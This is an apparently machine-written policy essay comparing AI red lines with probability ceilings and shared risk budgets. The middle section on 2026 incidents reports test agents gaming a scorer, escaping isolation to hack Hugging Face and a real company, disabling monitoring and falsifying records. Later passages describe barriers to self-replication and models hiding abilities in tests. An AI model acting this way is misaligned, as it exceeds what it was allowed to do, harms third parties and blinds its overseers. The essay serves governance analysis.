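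On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, though several other estimates were much lower. Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and he then asked Congress for approval. More Americans opposed a strike than supported one, and Congress looked likely to refuse.

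Before Congress could vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on terms on September 14, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By late June 2014 the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country, and the United States had not carried out the strike.

The attacks continued, with Syrian forces using chlorine from 2014. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and Donald Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at a Syrian airbase in response. A year later a chlorine attack in Douma killed 43 people, and the United States, Britain and France struck Syria together.

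Critics think Obama's decision not to strike Syria showed other governments that they could ignore American warnings, and some connect it to Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. That connection is speculative, since Russia had its own reasons for wanting Crimea. Defenders reply that the threat of force removed far more chemical weapons than bombing could have, and Obama later said he was proud of the decision.

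The red line failed to deter the Ghouta attack. The later threat of a strike achieved much more, although Syria kept or rebuilt some of its capacity to make sarin. Critics may overestimate what a prompt strike would have done, since the 2017 missile strike did not prevent the Douma attack.

The wording of the line also mattered, because "a whole bunch" left it unclear whether small attacks counted, and the response to them was modest. Syria did not have to hand over its chlorine because it has many industrial uses, although using it as a weapon is illegal. The settlement also required a stockpile that could be removed. If a state released a forbidden AI model on the internet, other governments could not collect every copy.

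### Seizing a gain before anyone responds

Altman (2015) argues in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that much of what happens in crises has little to do with signalling resolve. One state tries to make gains by fait accompli, taking what it wants without asking, and the other tries to prevent this. If the first state succeeds, the other must either accept the loss or start a fight to reverse it.

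Altman later counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a state gave up territory because of a public threat. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), his book *Taking Territory* finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small seizures have persisted. A state that takes a small region today usually hopes to avoid a war over it. In roughly a third of cases, the victim does not immediately try to retake the territory.

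States also look for weaknesses in each other's red lines. In Berlin in 1948, the Soviet Union and the Western powers each got around the other's position in a way that left the other to use force first. The Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, so the Western powers could not get through on the ground without force. They flew supplies in instead, and the Soviet Union could not stop them without shooting down aircraft.

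Many small steps can have the same effect. Schelling compared this to a child told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth punishing.

Suppose a treaty limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, and a state lets one of its companies exceed the limit by 5% and publish the result. Few governments would start a trade war over 5%. If the state then lets the company exceed the previous year's level by 5% every year, the company will be using more than twice the permitted computation after 15 years.

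Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so responding to a crossed limit is much more useful while training is still under way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would also monitor how large clusters of AI chips were being used, so they might discover a forbidden run before it finished. The draft suggests offering reluctant countries incentives, such as access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if those fail.

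### Responding to an event or an estimate

If a red line forbids an act, the parties can agree in advance how to respond if someone crosses it, and everyone can see if they don't respond. Under a probability ceiling, the estimate that triggered a response may later fall. Suppose the ceiling is one in 100 million a year, and analysts raise their estimate of the risk from one developer from one in 200 million to one in 50 million. A month later, the developer submits a new analysis that puts the risk at one in 120 million, which is below the ceiling. A government that had already imposed sanctions would look hasty, so governments would learn to wait before responding.

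But a rising estimate also allows a graded response before anyone has been harmed. A treaty with that ceiling might set these steps:

| Estimated chance of extinction per year | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in a billion | The developer reports its test results to all parties |
| Above 1 in 300 million | Outside experts review its safety case |
| Above 1 in 100 million | It may not release new models |
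| Above 1 in 10 million | It must stop training and restrict existing models |

Governments sacrifice little by taking the first steps, so a developer can believe they will take them. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* makes the related point that dividing a large threat into smaller ones helps, because carrying out the first makes the rest more believable.

The main weakness of such a scale is that honest estimates of risk differ by much more than its steps do. The top and bottom thresholds differ by a factor of 100, while the final estimates of the sceptical and concerned forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study differed by a factor of almost 200. One group of assessors could require only a report where another would stop all training.

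Red lines can have graded responses too, if the drafters add lesser events that precede the forbidden one. IDAIS wanted governments to agree on tripwires and contingency plans alongside its early-warning thresholds. For example, a successful self-copying test in a sealed laboratory could trigger an outside review, and an unapproved copy on the internet could trigger a shutdown. These events are harder to dispute than a change in a risk estimate, but they cover only the dangers that the drafters foresaw. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more aggressive early response, arguing that the threat of sabotage by rivals could deter states from seeking dominance in AI.

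### The break-ins of 2026

Incidents in 2026 give some idea of how a declared red line on AI would work. The largest began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

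Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of these systems leaked to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

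The cyberattack line in the IDAIS statement from Beijing has two conditions, autonomous action and "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The agents in these attacks acted largely on their own. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the OpenAI models were told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The reported harm was real, but it was far below the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic, and it is hard to equate with serious financial losses. If the line requires such losses to occur, these incidents probably did not cross it.

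Read literally, however, the line forbids the ability itself. An agent that can break into a well-run technology company without help could probably cause serious losses if it attacked a bank or a hospital. On that reading, at least some of these models crossed the line, possibly before anyone noticed.

The answer also depends on whether the rule covers a model with or without its safeguards. Anthropic ran these tests without the cyber safeguards it includes in its released models. It says the safeguards in one of those models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. A company could therefore argue that its product complied even if the underlying model did not.

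The incidents weaken the case that a red line gives governments a clear event to respond to. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. One of the Anthropic break-ins happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, after missing it in its first search.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had a biased way of reasoning about the evidence. When researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A government that had decided its response in July might have treated the incidents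 as the result of a faulty network connection.

Under a probability ceiling, assessors would have had to estimate the risk of catastrophe rather than decide whether the losses were serious. Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures could be, which is a reason to raise a risk estimate. But it also found no new kind of misalignment and no attempt by its models to coordinate or hide what they had done. METR found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated, and that some had falsified parts of their own records. Assessors could easily disagree about how much these findings should raise an estimate of catastrophic risk, so a ceiling might have led quickly to a review and soon afterward to a dispute over the estimate.

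### What governments did

No treaty specified how governments should respond, so American states used their existing powers. A coalition of states, including Iowa, wrote to OpenAI in August to demand transparency. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said the company had "badly managed a security test". The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then announced a subpoena. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

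California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, making it a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

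The suit shows that a government can act without a declared red line, but it came four months after the attack, and a court may take years to decide it. That delay is tolerable when the victim has already stopped the attack, but a lawsuit would be useless against a system that was spreading across the internet. The closest thing to an international response was the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September, which obliges neither country to act on a breach.

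A treaty could require a faster and harsher response, but this might discourage companies from reporting what went wrong. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR acknowledges that it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting such scrutiny when it made decisions about drafting the report. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring. If the first reported crossing of a red line automatically brought sanctions on a whole country, its government would have a strong reason to help its companies hide the next one.

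## Dividing a global risk budget among states and developers

The parties to a worldwide probability ceiling have to turn it into a separate limit for each developer, because no single developer controls the world's total risk. They also have to agree on how much risk to allow each one. A red line doesn't need to be divided this way, since it applies to every country and company in the same words.

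### The arithmetic of a shared budget

Let B be the risk budget and pᵢ the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe in a given year. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The rule is therefore

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ B

When the probabilities are small, the left side is almost exactly p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, so the developers' allowances must add up to no more than B.

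If 20 developers equally share a risk budget of one in 10,000 a year, each may create a risk of one in 200,000. If five new companies enter with the same allowance, the total rises to 1.25 in 10,000, although every company is within its limit. To get back within the budget, the parties would have to cut everyone's allowance to one in 250,000, so an existing company would need to reduce its risk by a fifth even if it had changed nothing. Under a red line, new entrants don't change anyone else's obligations.

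The parties could instead give the first 20 developers one in 250,000 each and keep the rest in reserve, enough for five more. They would also need a rule about corporate structure, since a company could otherwise split in two and claim two shares.

### Shared causes and interactions

AI developers use similar training methods and safety techniques, so their risks are not independent. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, analysed the same problem for microbes carried to Mars by spacecraft. Suppose each microbe has a one in 10,000 chance of surviving and spreading. If the microbes survive or die independently, a million of them will almost certainly contaminate the planet. But if the only doubt is whether Mars is habitable, either every microbe can spread or none can, and the chance that a million microbes will contaminate it is still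 one in 10,000.

AI developers are probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose all 20 rely on one safety technique that has a one in 20,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would give each developer an independent one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Each still has a risk of one in 200,000. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is (1 − 0.9²⁰)/20,000, or about 0.44 in 10,000, less than half the sum of their individual risks. Five more developers would raise it only to 0.46 in 10,000.

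If 20 developers depend on the same technique, it is hard to say how much of the risk budget each one uses. Any of them can argue that it adds almost no risk, because the other 19 already depend on that technique.

If each developer's risk figure includes every catastrophe in which its systems play a part, the total risk can't exceed the sum of those figures, even when catastrophes share causes. But if each company assesses its own systems in isolation, the total can exceed the sum, because the assessments may miss catastrophes that arise from interactions between companies' systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, separates interactions from correlated losses. One of its examples is an AI agent at one bank dealing with an agent at another.

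Suppose each pair of developers adds a one in a million chance a year of a catastrophe that neither would cause alone. Twenty developers form 190 pairs, which raise the total risk from one in 10,000 to 2.9 in 10,000. With 25 developers and 300 pairs, the total reaches 4.25 in 10,000. Competition could have a similar effect if each new rival makes the others rush. Adding up separate assessments therefore overstates the danger from shared flaws and misses the danger from interactions, and nobody knows which error is larger for AI.

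### When states shared a probability

States have shared a probability budget before. In the 1960s COSPAR, an international committee of space scientists, set a limit of one in 1,000 on the chance that all missions together would contaminate a planet such as Mars while scientists were still searching it for life. Tennen (2002), in *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, describes how each spacefaring nation received a fraction of the limit and divided it among its own missions.

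The American authorities based each mission's allowance on the number of flights COSPAR expected. Hall's *Planetary Quarantine* lists an allowance of one in 10,000 for each of the two Viking launches to Mars, so together they could use a fifth of the world's budget. According to Hall, the method favoured spacecraft that flew past or orbited a planet, because they could often meet their allowances with reliable guidance systems, while landers needed expensive decontamination.

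*The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model* (Chamberlain, 1967) divided the contamination risk allowed for one planned Mars mission among dozens of possible routes, using the same sum of small probabilities. Chamberlain conceded that the chance of having overlooked an important route might exceed the tiny allowance reserved for unforeseen ones.

The scheme also depended on the probability that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars, which nobody could measure. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, estimates of it varied by a factor of as much as ten billion between 1964 and 1978. COSPAR abandoned the overall ceiling in 1984 and instead sorted missions into categories with set requirements. Under later rules, a Mars lander without life-detection instruments could carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, a count that technicians can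 estimate from samples.

US-Soviet rivalry also strained the scheme. A 1967 article, *Planetary Contamination II*, argued that American restraint could not reduce the chance of contamination below what Soviet missions had already created. It called stricter American rules "illogical" and suggested setting the US contribution to the risk at some fraction of the Soviet one. Calculating that fraction required details of how the Soviet Union sterilised its spacecraft, which it had not fully disclosed.

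The same argument would come up with AI. Suppose 19 developers each keep their annual risk of causing a catastrophe to one in 200,000, and a twentieth has a risk of one in 1,000. If the 19 shut down, the total risk would fall by only about 9%. But if the catastrophe is extinction, this would prevent about 760,000 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion, as many as if the twentieth developer didn't exist. The shutdown would prevent fewer deaths only if it helped the twentieth developer get ahead.

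COSPAR shows that states can divide a probability when few of them are involved and little money is at stake. AI involves many more participants and far more money, and its risk estimates are probably no better than those for microbes on Mars.

### Rules of division

The table divides an annual risk budget of 100 in a million (one in 10,000) under each of four rules. It assumes that 12 of the 20 existing developers are American, six are Chinese and none are Indian.

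| Rule | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 193 states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shares by population | 4 | 17 | 18 |
| Shares by past activity | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Half by population, half by past activity | 32 | 23.5 | 9 |

Giving every state an equal share of the budget favours small countries, most of which have no frontier developer and could only sell or withhold their share. Under this rule, the 12 American companies would each be allowed a risk of about one in 23 million. Dividing the budget by population favours China and India, and reflects the idea that everyone has an equal claim to it.

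Dividing by past activity favours the companies and countries that already create most of the risk. It disrupts existing businesses least, so they are more likely to accept it, but it rewards anyone who expands quickly before the shares are fixed. The last row follows a proposal for carbon emissions. *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions* (Raupach et al., 2014) blended each country's share of current emissions with its share of world population, using weights that negotiators could choose.

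A rule based on the cost of reducing risk would give larger allowances to developers that find it expensive to become safer. This would lower the total cost, but developers would have a reason to exaggerate their costs, and one that had neglected safety research might get a larger allowance for that reason.

Trading risk allowances can shift reductions to the developers who can make them most cheaply, without anyone having to declare their costs. Suppose two developers each have a risk of eight in a million and an allowance of five in a million. Reducing risk by one in a million costs the first $10 million and the second $100 million. If each makes its own cuts, they spend $330 million in total. If the first cuts its risk by six in a million and sells its spare allowance of three in a million to the second, the total risk is the same and the cuts cost $60 million.

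*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites the success of tradable permits in reducing air pollution, although its own scheme is meant to make AI more efficient rather than to prevent catastrophes. Trading catastrophic risk has an extra problem because a developer could lower its risk estimate by changing a few assumptions, then sell the unused part of its allowance. The buyer would take on more risk even though the seller's risk had not fallen.

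The parties could also auction the whole budget. The richest developers would probably win most of it, but the proceeds could go to people everywhere, including those who get little from AI. If the allowances were given away for free, their value would go to whoever received them.

Another approach is to charge for risk without fixing the total. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that governments insure developers against catastrophe and charge them fees based on their risk. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers, with a scoring system meant to reward honest answers. There is a good economic argument for pricing risk, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. The hundredth one-in-a-million risk adds as many expected deaths as the first, whether or not it exceeds the budget.

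However, few companies could pay a fee covering the full expected loss, so such a fee would exclude most developers even at risks the example budget allows. At the $9.1 million per life that the US Department of Transportation once used, a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of about $73 billion. A developer with a risk of one in 200,000 would owe about $364 billion a year.

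### How far the carbon comparison goes

The carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. In 2021 the UN's climate science panel put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or 400 billion for a 67% chance. Governments therefore have to choose a probability to set the total, but they then divide tonnes, whereas under an AI risk budget they would have to divide the probability itself.

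AI risk is much harder to measure than carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and governments can calculate most emissions from records of fuel use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If estimates of existing harm span a factor of ten, estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe will be much less certain. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such estimates as a basis for policy, and on that view there is no risk budget to divide.

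The two budgets also run down differently. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but a commenter on *Risk contracts*, a LessWrong post, notes that someone who goes to the theatre on Friday and comes home unharmed can use their whole risk budget again on Saturday. An AI training run that ends safely also frees its share of the budget, though budgets that renew every year still allow a large cumulative risk. A model that anyone can download is more like carbon dioxide, because its risk persists after release. If a developer releases one such model a year and each adds a lasting risk of one in a million a year, the first five use up its annual allowance of one in 200,000. It can't release a sixth unless the older models become less dangerous.

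If one country emits too much greenhouse gas, warming gets somewhat worse and the others can make up the difference, but a catastrophe caused by one AI developer would use up everyone's risk budget at once. Even if people survived it, they would probably demand that the other 19 developers shut down too, however careful those had been. Each developer therefore has a strong interest in inspecting its rivals.

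Carbon emissions and AI development both endanger people who gain little from them. A farmer in Malawi faces the same chance of extinction from AI as a shareholder in San Francisco. But the case for equal emission rights per person is stronger than the case for equal rights to create AI risk. The philosopher Henry Shue distinguished luxury emissions from subsistence emissions, which poor people need for things like cooking and growing food. Hardly anyone needs to create a risk of extinction to survive. For AI, an equal share therefore makes more sense as compensation for bearing the risk than as a right to create it, which favours auctioning those rights and dividing the proceeds equally among everyone.

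Governments have never agreed on a formula for dividing the carbon budget. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits for industrialised countries relative to their past emissions, usually those of 1990, but the United States never ratified it and China and India had no binding targets. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. An AI risk budget will probably be harder to divide, because governments can measure emissions but can only estimate the risk from AI.

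### Risks that add up inside a red line

Red lines avoid this bargaining, but they do not limit how many developers may operate just inside them. Even if each permitted system poses very little risk, enough of them together can make a catastrophe almost certain. The table assumes that each system just inside the line has an independent one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year.

| Systems just inside the line | Chance of at least one catastrophe a year |
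|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

This is the marksman and two skiers problem on a much larger scale, because acts that are each permissible add up to an impermissible total risk. These figures would be lower if the systems shared flaws and higher if they interacted, but the red line does not limit the number of systems.

*Taking control* (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. It would not limit how many systems people could build below that cap. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can reach the permitted level, so the total risk could rise every year even if everyone complied. Drafters could limit the number of systems near the cap, but they would then have to decide who gets permits to build them.

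### What AI proposals have specified

No AI proposal appears to set a worldwide budget for the probability of catastrophe and divide it among states or developers. *CENTRY* (2026) uses the term "risk budget", but it divides the budget among the data, hardware and models of a single AI system. Ziosi and colleagues list measuring how risk builds up across the whole industry as an open problem.

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for all companies, based on expected harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons, a measure close to the budget's unit of account. They illustrate the method for cyberattacks with provisional numbers, but found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. Because each company would face the same minimum standard, total expected harm would still grow with the number of companies.

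Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, deals with the total more directly, by analogy with bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Each model's score is its training compute multiplied by its autonomy and its reach. Regulators would add up the scores of the most important laboratories' models and require stronger safeguards from those laboratories when the total rose quickly. One laboratory's growth could therefore tighten the rules for the others, as in a shared budget. But the score is not a probability, and Mehta does not set a maximum for it.

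Existing risk would probably exceed a real budget from the start. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI, assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. They still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk. Even spread over 50 years, 5% is about one in 1,000 a year, so each risk alone would be ten times the entire example budget. If those catastrophes are severe enough to count against the budget, the parties would have to divide cuts in existing risk among themselves before they could allocate any allowances.

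## Limits that combine prohibitions with probabilities

A red line does not limit the total risk from systems that do not cross it, and a probability ceiling depends on estimates that rival governments may not trust. Drafters could combine the two so that each partly makes up for the other's weakness. The table shows four ways to do this, with illustrative numbers.

| Design | What an AI treaty might say | What the probability does |
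|---|---|---|
| Ban with a numeric standard of proof | No unapproved self-copying, and developers must show that its chance is at most one in 10,000 a year | Sets how much a developer has to prove |
| Bans derived from a ceiling | No system may have certain listed abilities | Helps drafters choose the abilities, but stays out of the text |
| Bans for the worst events, estimates for the rest | No system that could escape human control; other risks must stay below set limits | Governs only the lesser dangers |
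| Bands | No release above one in a million a year; no further action below one in 100 million; in between, reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable | Decides which rule applies |

A ban with a numeric standard of proof contains two rules. The first forbids a behaviour, whatever the developer expected, and the second sets how unlikely the developer must show that behaviour to be before release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* comes close to this design, since it would require developers to redesign any system they cannot show will stay within a red line, but it gives no figure. Adding one would make the implied tolerance explicit, so nobody could call the red line a hidden probability ceiling.

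Drafters can derive bans from a probability ceiling, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for capability thresholds. Suppose they accept a one in 100 million chance a year of extinction through self-replication, and think that one unapproved copy in 1,000 would lead to extinction. The chance of an unapproved copy can then be at most one in 100,000 a year. They work out which abilities would push the chance above that limit, ban those abilities and leave the calculation out of the treaty. Inspectors only have to test for the banned abilities. But if one copy in ten would in fact lead to extinction, the bans allow 100 times the risk the drafters intended.

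### Bans for the worst events

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero". It proposes requiring proof of safety against those harms and estimating the risk of others. It bases this argument on five industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) that all combine deterministic and probabilistic analysis. Deterministic analysis tests whether a system survives a specified accident under pessimistic assumptions, with a pass or fail result. Probabilistic analysis is meant to cover every credible accident and estimate how likely each one is.

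An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, which excludes probability estimates. Engineers have still used such estimates to study new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries. Banks rely mostly on probabilities, and regulators add stress tests that assume a severe recession.

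Deterministic analysis struggles to predict accidents with several causes, such as the chain of equipment failures and human errors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Probabilistic methods, which an American study applied to reactors in 1975, are better at modelling such combinations.

None of these industries reduces the probability of disaster to zero. For example, an airliner that can climb on one engine can still crash if both fail. The survey therefore supports pass-or-fail tests for the worst events, but not the stronger claim that their probability must be zero.

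Touzet and colleagues accept that AI developers cannot yet provide deterministic guarantees. Reactor designers know the physics well enough to list the accidents a plant must withstand. AI developers train their models instead of designing each part, so they cannot write a complete list of possible accidents, and a model may find a way around a rule that looked sound. No one can safely stage a loss of human control to see what happens. Touzet and colleagues also expect firm guarantees to become necessary at about the point where estimates become less reliable, because models dangerous enough to need guarantees may hide their abilities in tests. They want much more research on AI that developers can prove safe. Until that research succeeds, their design would either keep the most capable systems off the market or accept weaker evidence than it requires.

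### Three bands of risk

British safety regulation divides risk into three bands. Koessler and colleagues report that, in the nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That test goes back to a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an unsupported underground roadway collapsed.

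Behrens and Özcan contrast British practice with American practice, which relies more on numerical limits. A British operator submits a safety case that identifies the hazards and explains why further reductions in risk would cost too much. The regulator judges each plant separately, so two plants may have different safeguards.

Suppose an AI model has a one in 10 million chance of causing extinction each year, which falls in the middle band of the table and amounts to 800 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that halves the risk prevents 400 of those deaths, a benefit of about $3.6 billion a year at the $9.1 million per life that American regulators have used. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the developer has to adopt the safeguard unless it costs more than about $10.9 billion a year.

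This developer would already comply with a simple ceiling of one in a million and could ignore the safeguard. But bands are politically difficult, because a government has to state both an acceptable chance of extinction and a price for a life. The calculation also counts only people alive today, so a government that cared about later generations would have to demand more of developers.

### Practical elimination in nuclear safety

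Nuclear regulators have gone furthest in forbidding an event that they cannot rule out. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, they wanted new reactors to limit the consequences of even a core meltdown. Designers could not do this for some meltdowns, because an explosion might break the containment building and release radioactivity before people nearby could take shelter or leave.

*The “practical elimination” approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020), from France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, explains the compromise. Regulators wanted to eliminate these accidents, but nobody can prove that an accident has been eliminated unless it is physically impossible. The 1993 safety objectives for future reactors in France and Germany therefore introduced the term "practically eliminated". Under the standards of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, an accident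 qualifies if it is physically impossible or if experts are highly confident that it is extremely unlikely.

A proof that an accident is impossible has to rest on the laws of nature. The coolant in these reactors contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the reaction, so a sudden inflow of water without boron could be dangerous. Designers can rule out this accident by making the tanks of boron-free water too small to cause it. They cannot rely on a valve or an operator for the proof, because either might fail.

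If an accident is possible, the designer needs several robust and independent lines of defence that can withstand human error and hazards such as earthquakes. At the Flamanville 3 reactor in France, operators have to open valves by hand to prevent one type of meltdown. The designer must therefore show that the operators would have clear information and enough time to open them.

Probabilities can support this argument but cannot replace it. The French and German guidelines say that no general cut-off probability is enough to show practical elimination. The IAEA adds that a designer who meets a probability target may still have to install any reasonable further safeguards. A designer who uses probabilities must also add up those of all the accident sequences and keep the total within any target for large releases.

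Regulators set numerical goals for less severe events. In 1999 an international advisory group proposed that future plants have at most one case of severe core damage per 100,000 years of operation. Nuclear safety therefore combines a numerical goal for meltdowns with something close to a ban on the worst releases. Countries disagree about how far the near-ban extends. In *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs*, WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, reports that all its members apply the near-ban to accidents in which containment fails early, but only some apply it when containment fails late.

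### Purposes and quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban with limits on quantity rather than probability. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), explains that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Syria's chlorine attacks therefore broke the treaty, even though chlorine is not on any of its lists of chemicals.

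The treaty adds strict limits for its most dangerous list, which includes sarin and mustard gas. US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the rules:

- A country may use these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks.
- It may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time.
- It must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres.
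- One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it or accept inspections.

The treaty, which the OPCW oversees, has separate rules for two further lists.

The one-tonne limit applies to chemicals kept for purposes the treaty permits. A country that keeps five kilograms of sarin to test protective suits may be complying, but keeping even one gram for an attack breaks the treaty. The limit restricts how much a country could turn into weapons if it lied about its purpose, and inspectors can check it by weighing the chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly ban AI systems from copying themselves without approval and cap the number of approved copies, a number that is much easier to measure than a probability.

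The convention still uses estimates of the risk a facility poses to the treaty's purpose to set the number and intensity of inspections there. Inspectors might visit the wrong laboratory because of a poor estimate, but the weapons the convention bans would still be illegal.

### The two tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and manipulation by subliminal techniques. For the most powerful general-purpose models, it instead requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice for these models calls for risk modelling with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. Fines can reach up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, compared with up to 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose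 models.

This resembles the division that Touzet and colleagues propose, but they would ban the worst outcomes and estimate the risk of the rest, whereas the Act bans social scoring and leaves biological attacks and loss of control to risk assessment. One likely reason is that a company decides whether to run a social scoring system but can only estimate whether its model will escape control. The Act shows that one law can contain both bans and risk assessments, but it offers little help in drafting a ban on a catastrophic behaviour that developers cannot predict.

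### A worked rule for self-replication

Drafters could apply a numeric standard of proof to self-replication and borrow some safeguards from nuclear regulation. Every number in this example is illustrative.

The ban prohibits an AI system from starting a running copy of itself, or sending its weights to a computer where a copy could run, unless a named person has approved that copy. It does not cover copies that a company's staff or its ordinary software start to serve more customers. One person may approve at most 50 copies a day, because someone who approves thousands is not reviewing them.

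**The standard of proof.** Before release, the developer must show with 95% confidence that the chance of an unapproved copy is at most one in 10,000 a year across all uses of the model. With 20 models at this limit, the chance of at least one unapproved copy is about one in 500 a year. If one such copy in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk of extinction would be one in 500,000 a year, or 200 times Stuart Russell's ceiling. Meeting his ceiling would require a limit of one in 2 million a year for each model. Drafters would have to choose between a standard that developers might soon meet and one that gives the protection Russell wants.

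**The evidence.** Clean test results cannot support such a low figure by themselves, so the developer submits a safety case based on several barriers. It might argue that the model will attempt an unapproved copy at most ten times a year, that access controls will fail in one attempt in 1,000, and that monitoring will miss one in 100 of those failures. The chance of an unapproved copy is then

10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

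which just meets the standard. But if a trick that defeats the access controls also defeats the monitoring half the time, the chance is about one in 200, which is 50 times the limit. The regulator therefore requires outside experts to attack the barriers together as well as separately.

At least one barrier must also be a physical limit that the model cannot change, like the small water tanks in a reactor. A connection that carries at most 10 megabits a second would take 18.5 days to send a two-terabyte model, which would give staff time to notice. Inspectors would have to check that there was no second connection and that the model could not compress its weights to a fraction of that size.

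A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control access to the model or monitor its use. It could meet the standard only by showing that the model cannot copy itself even after other people modify it, and few capable models would pass.

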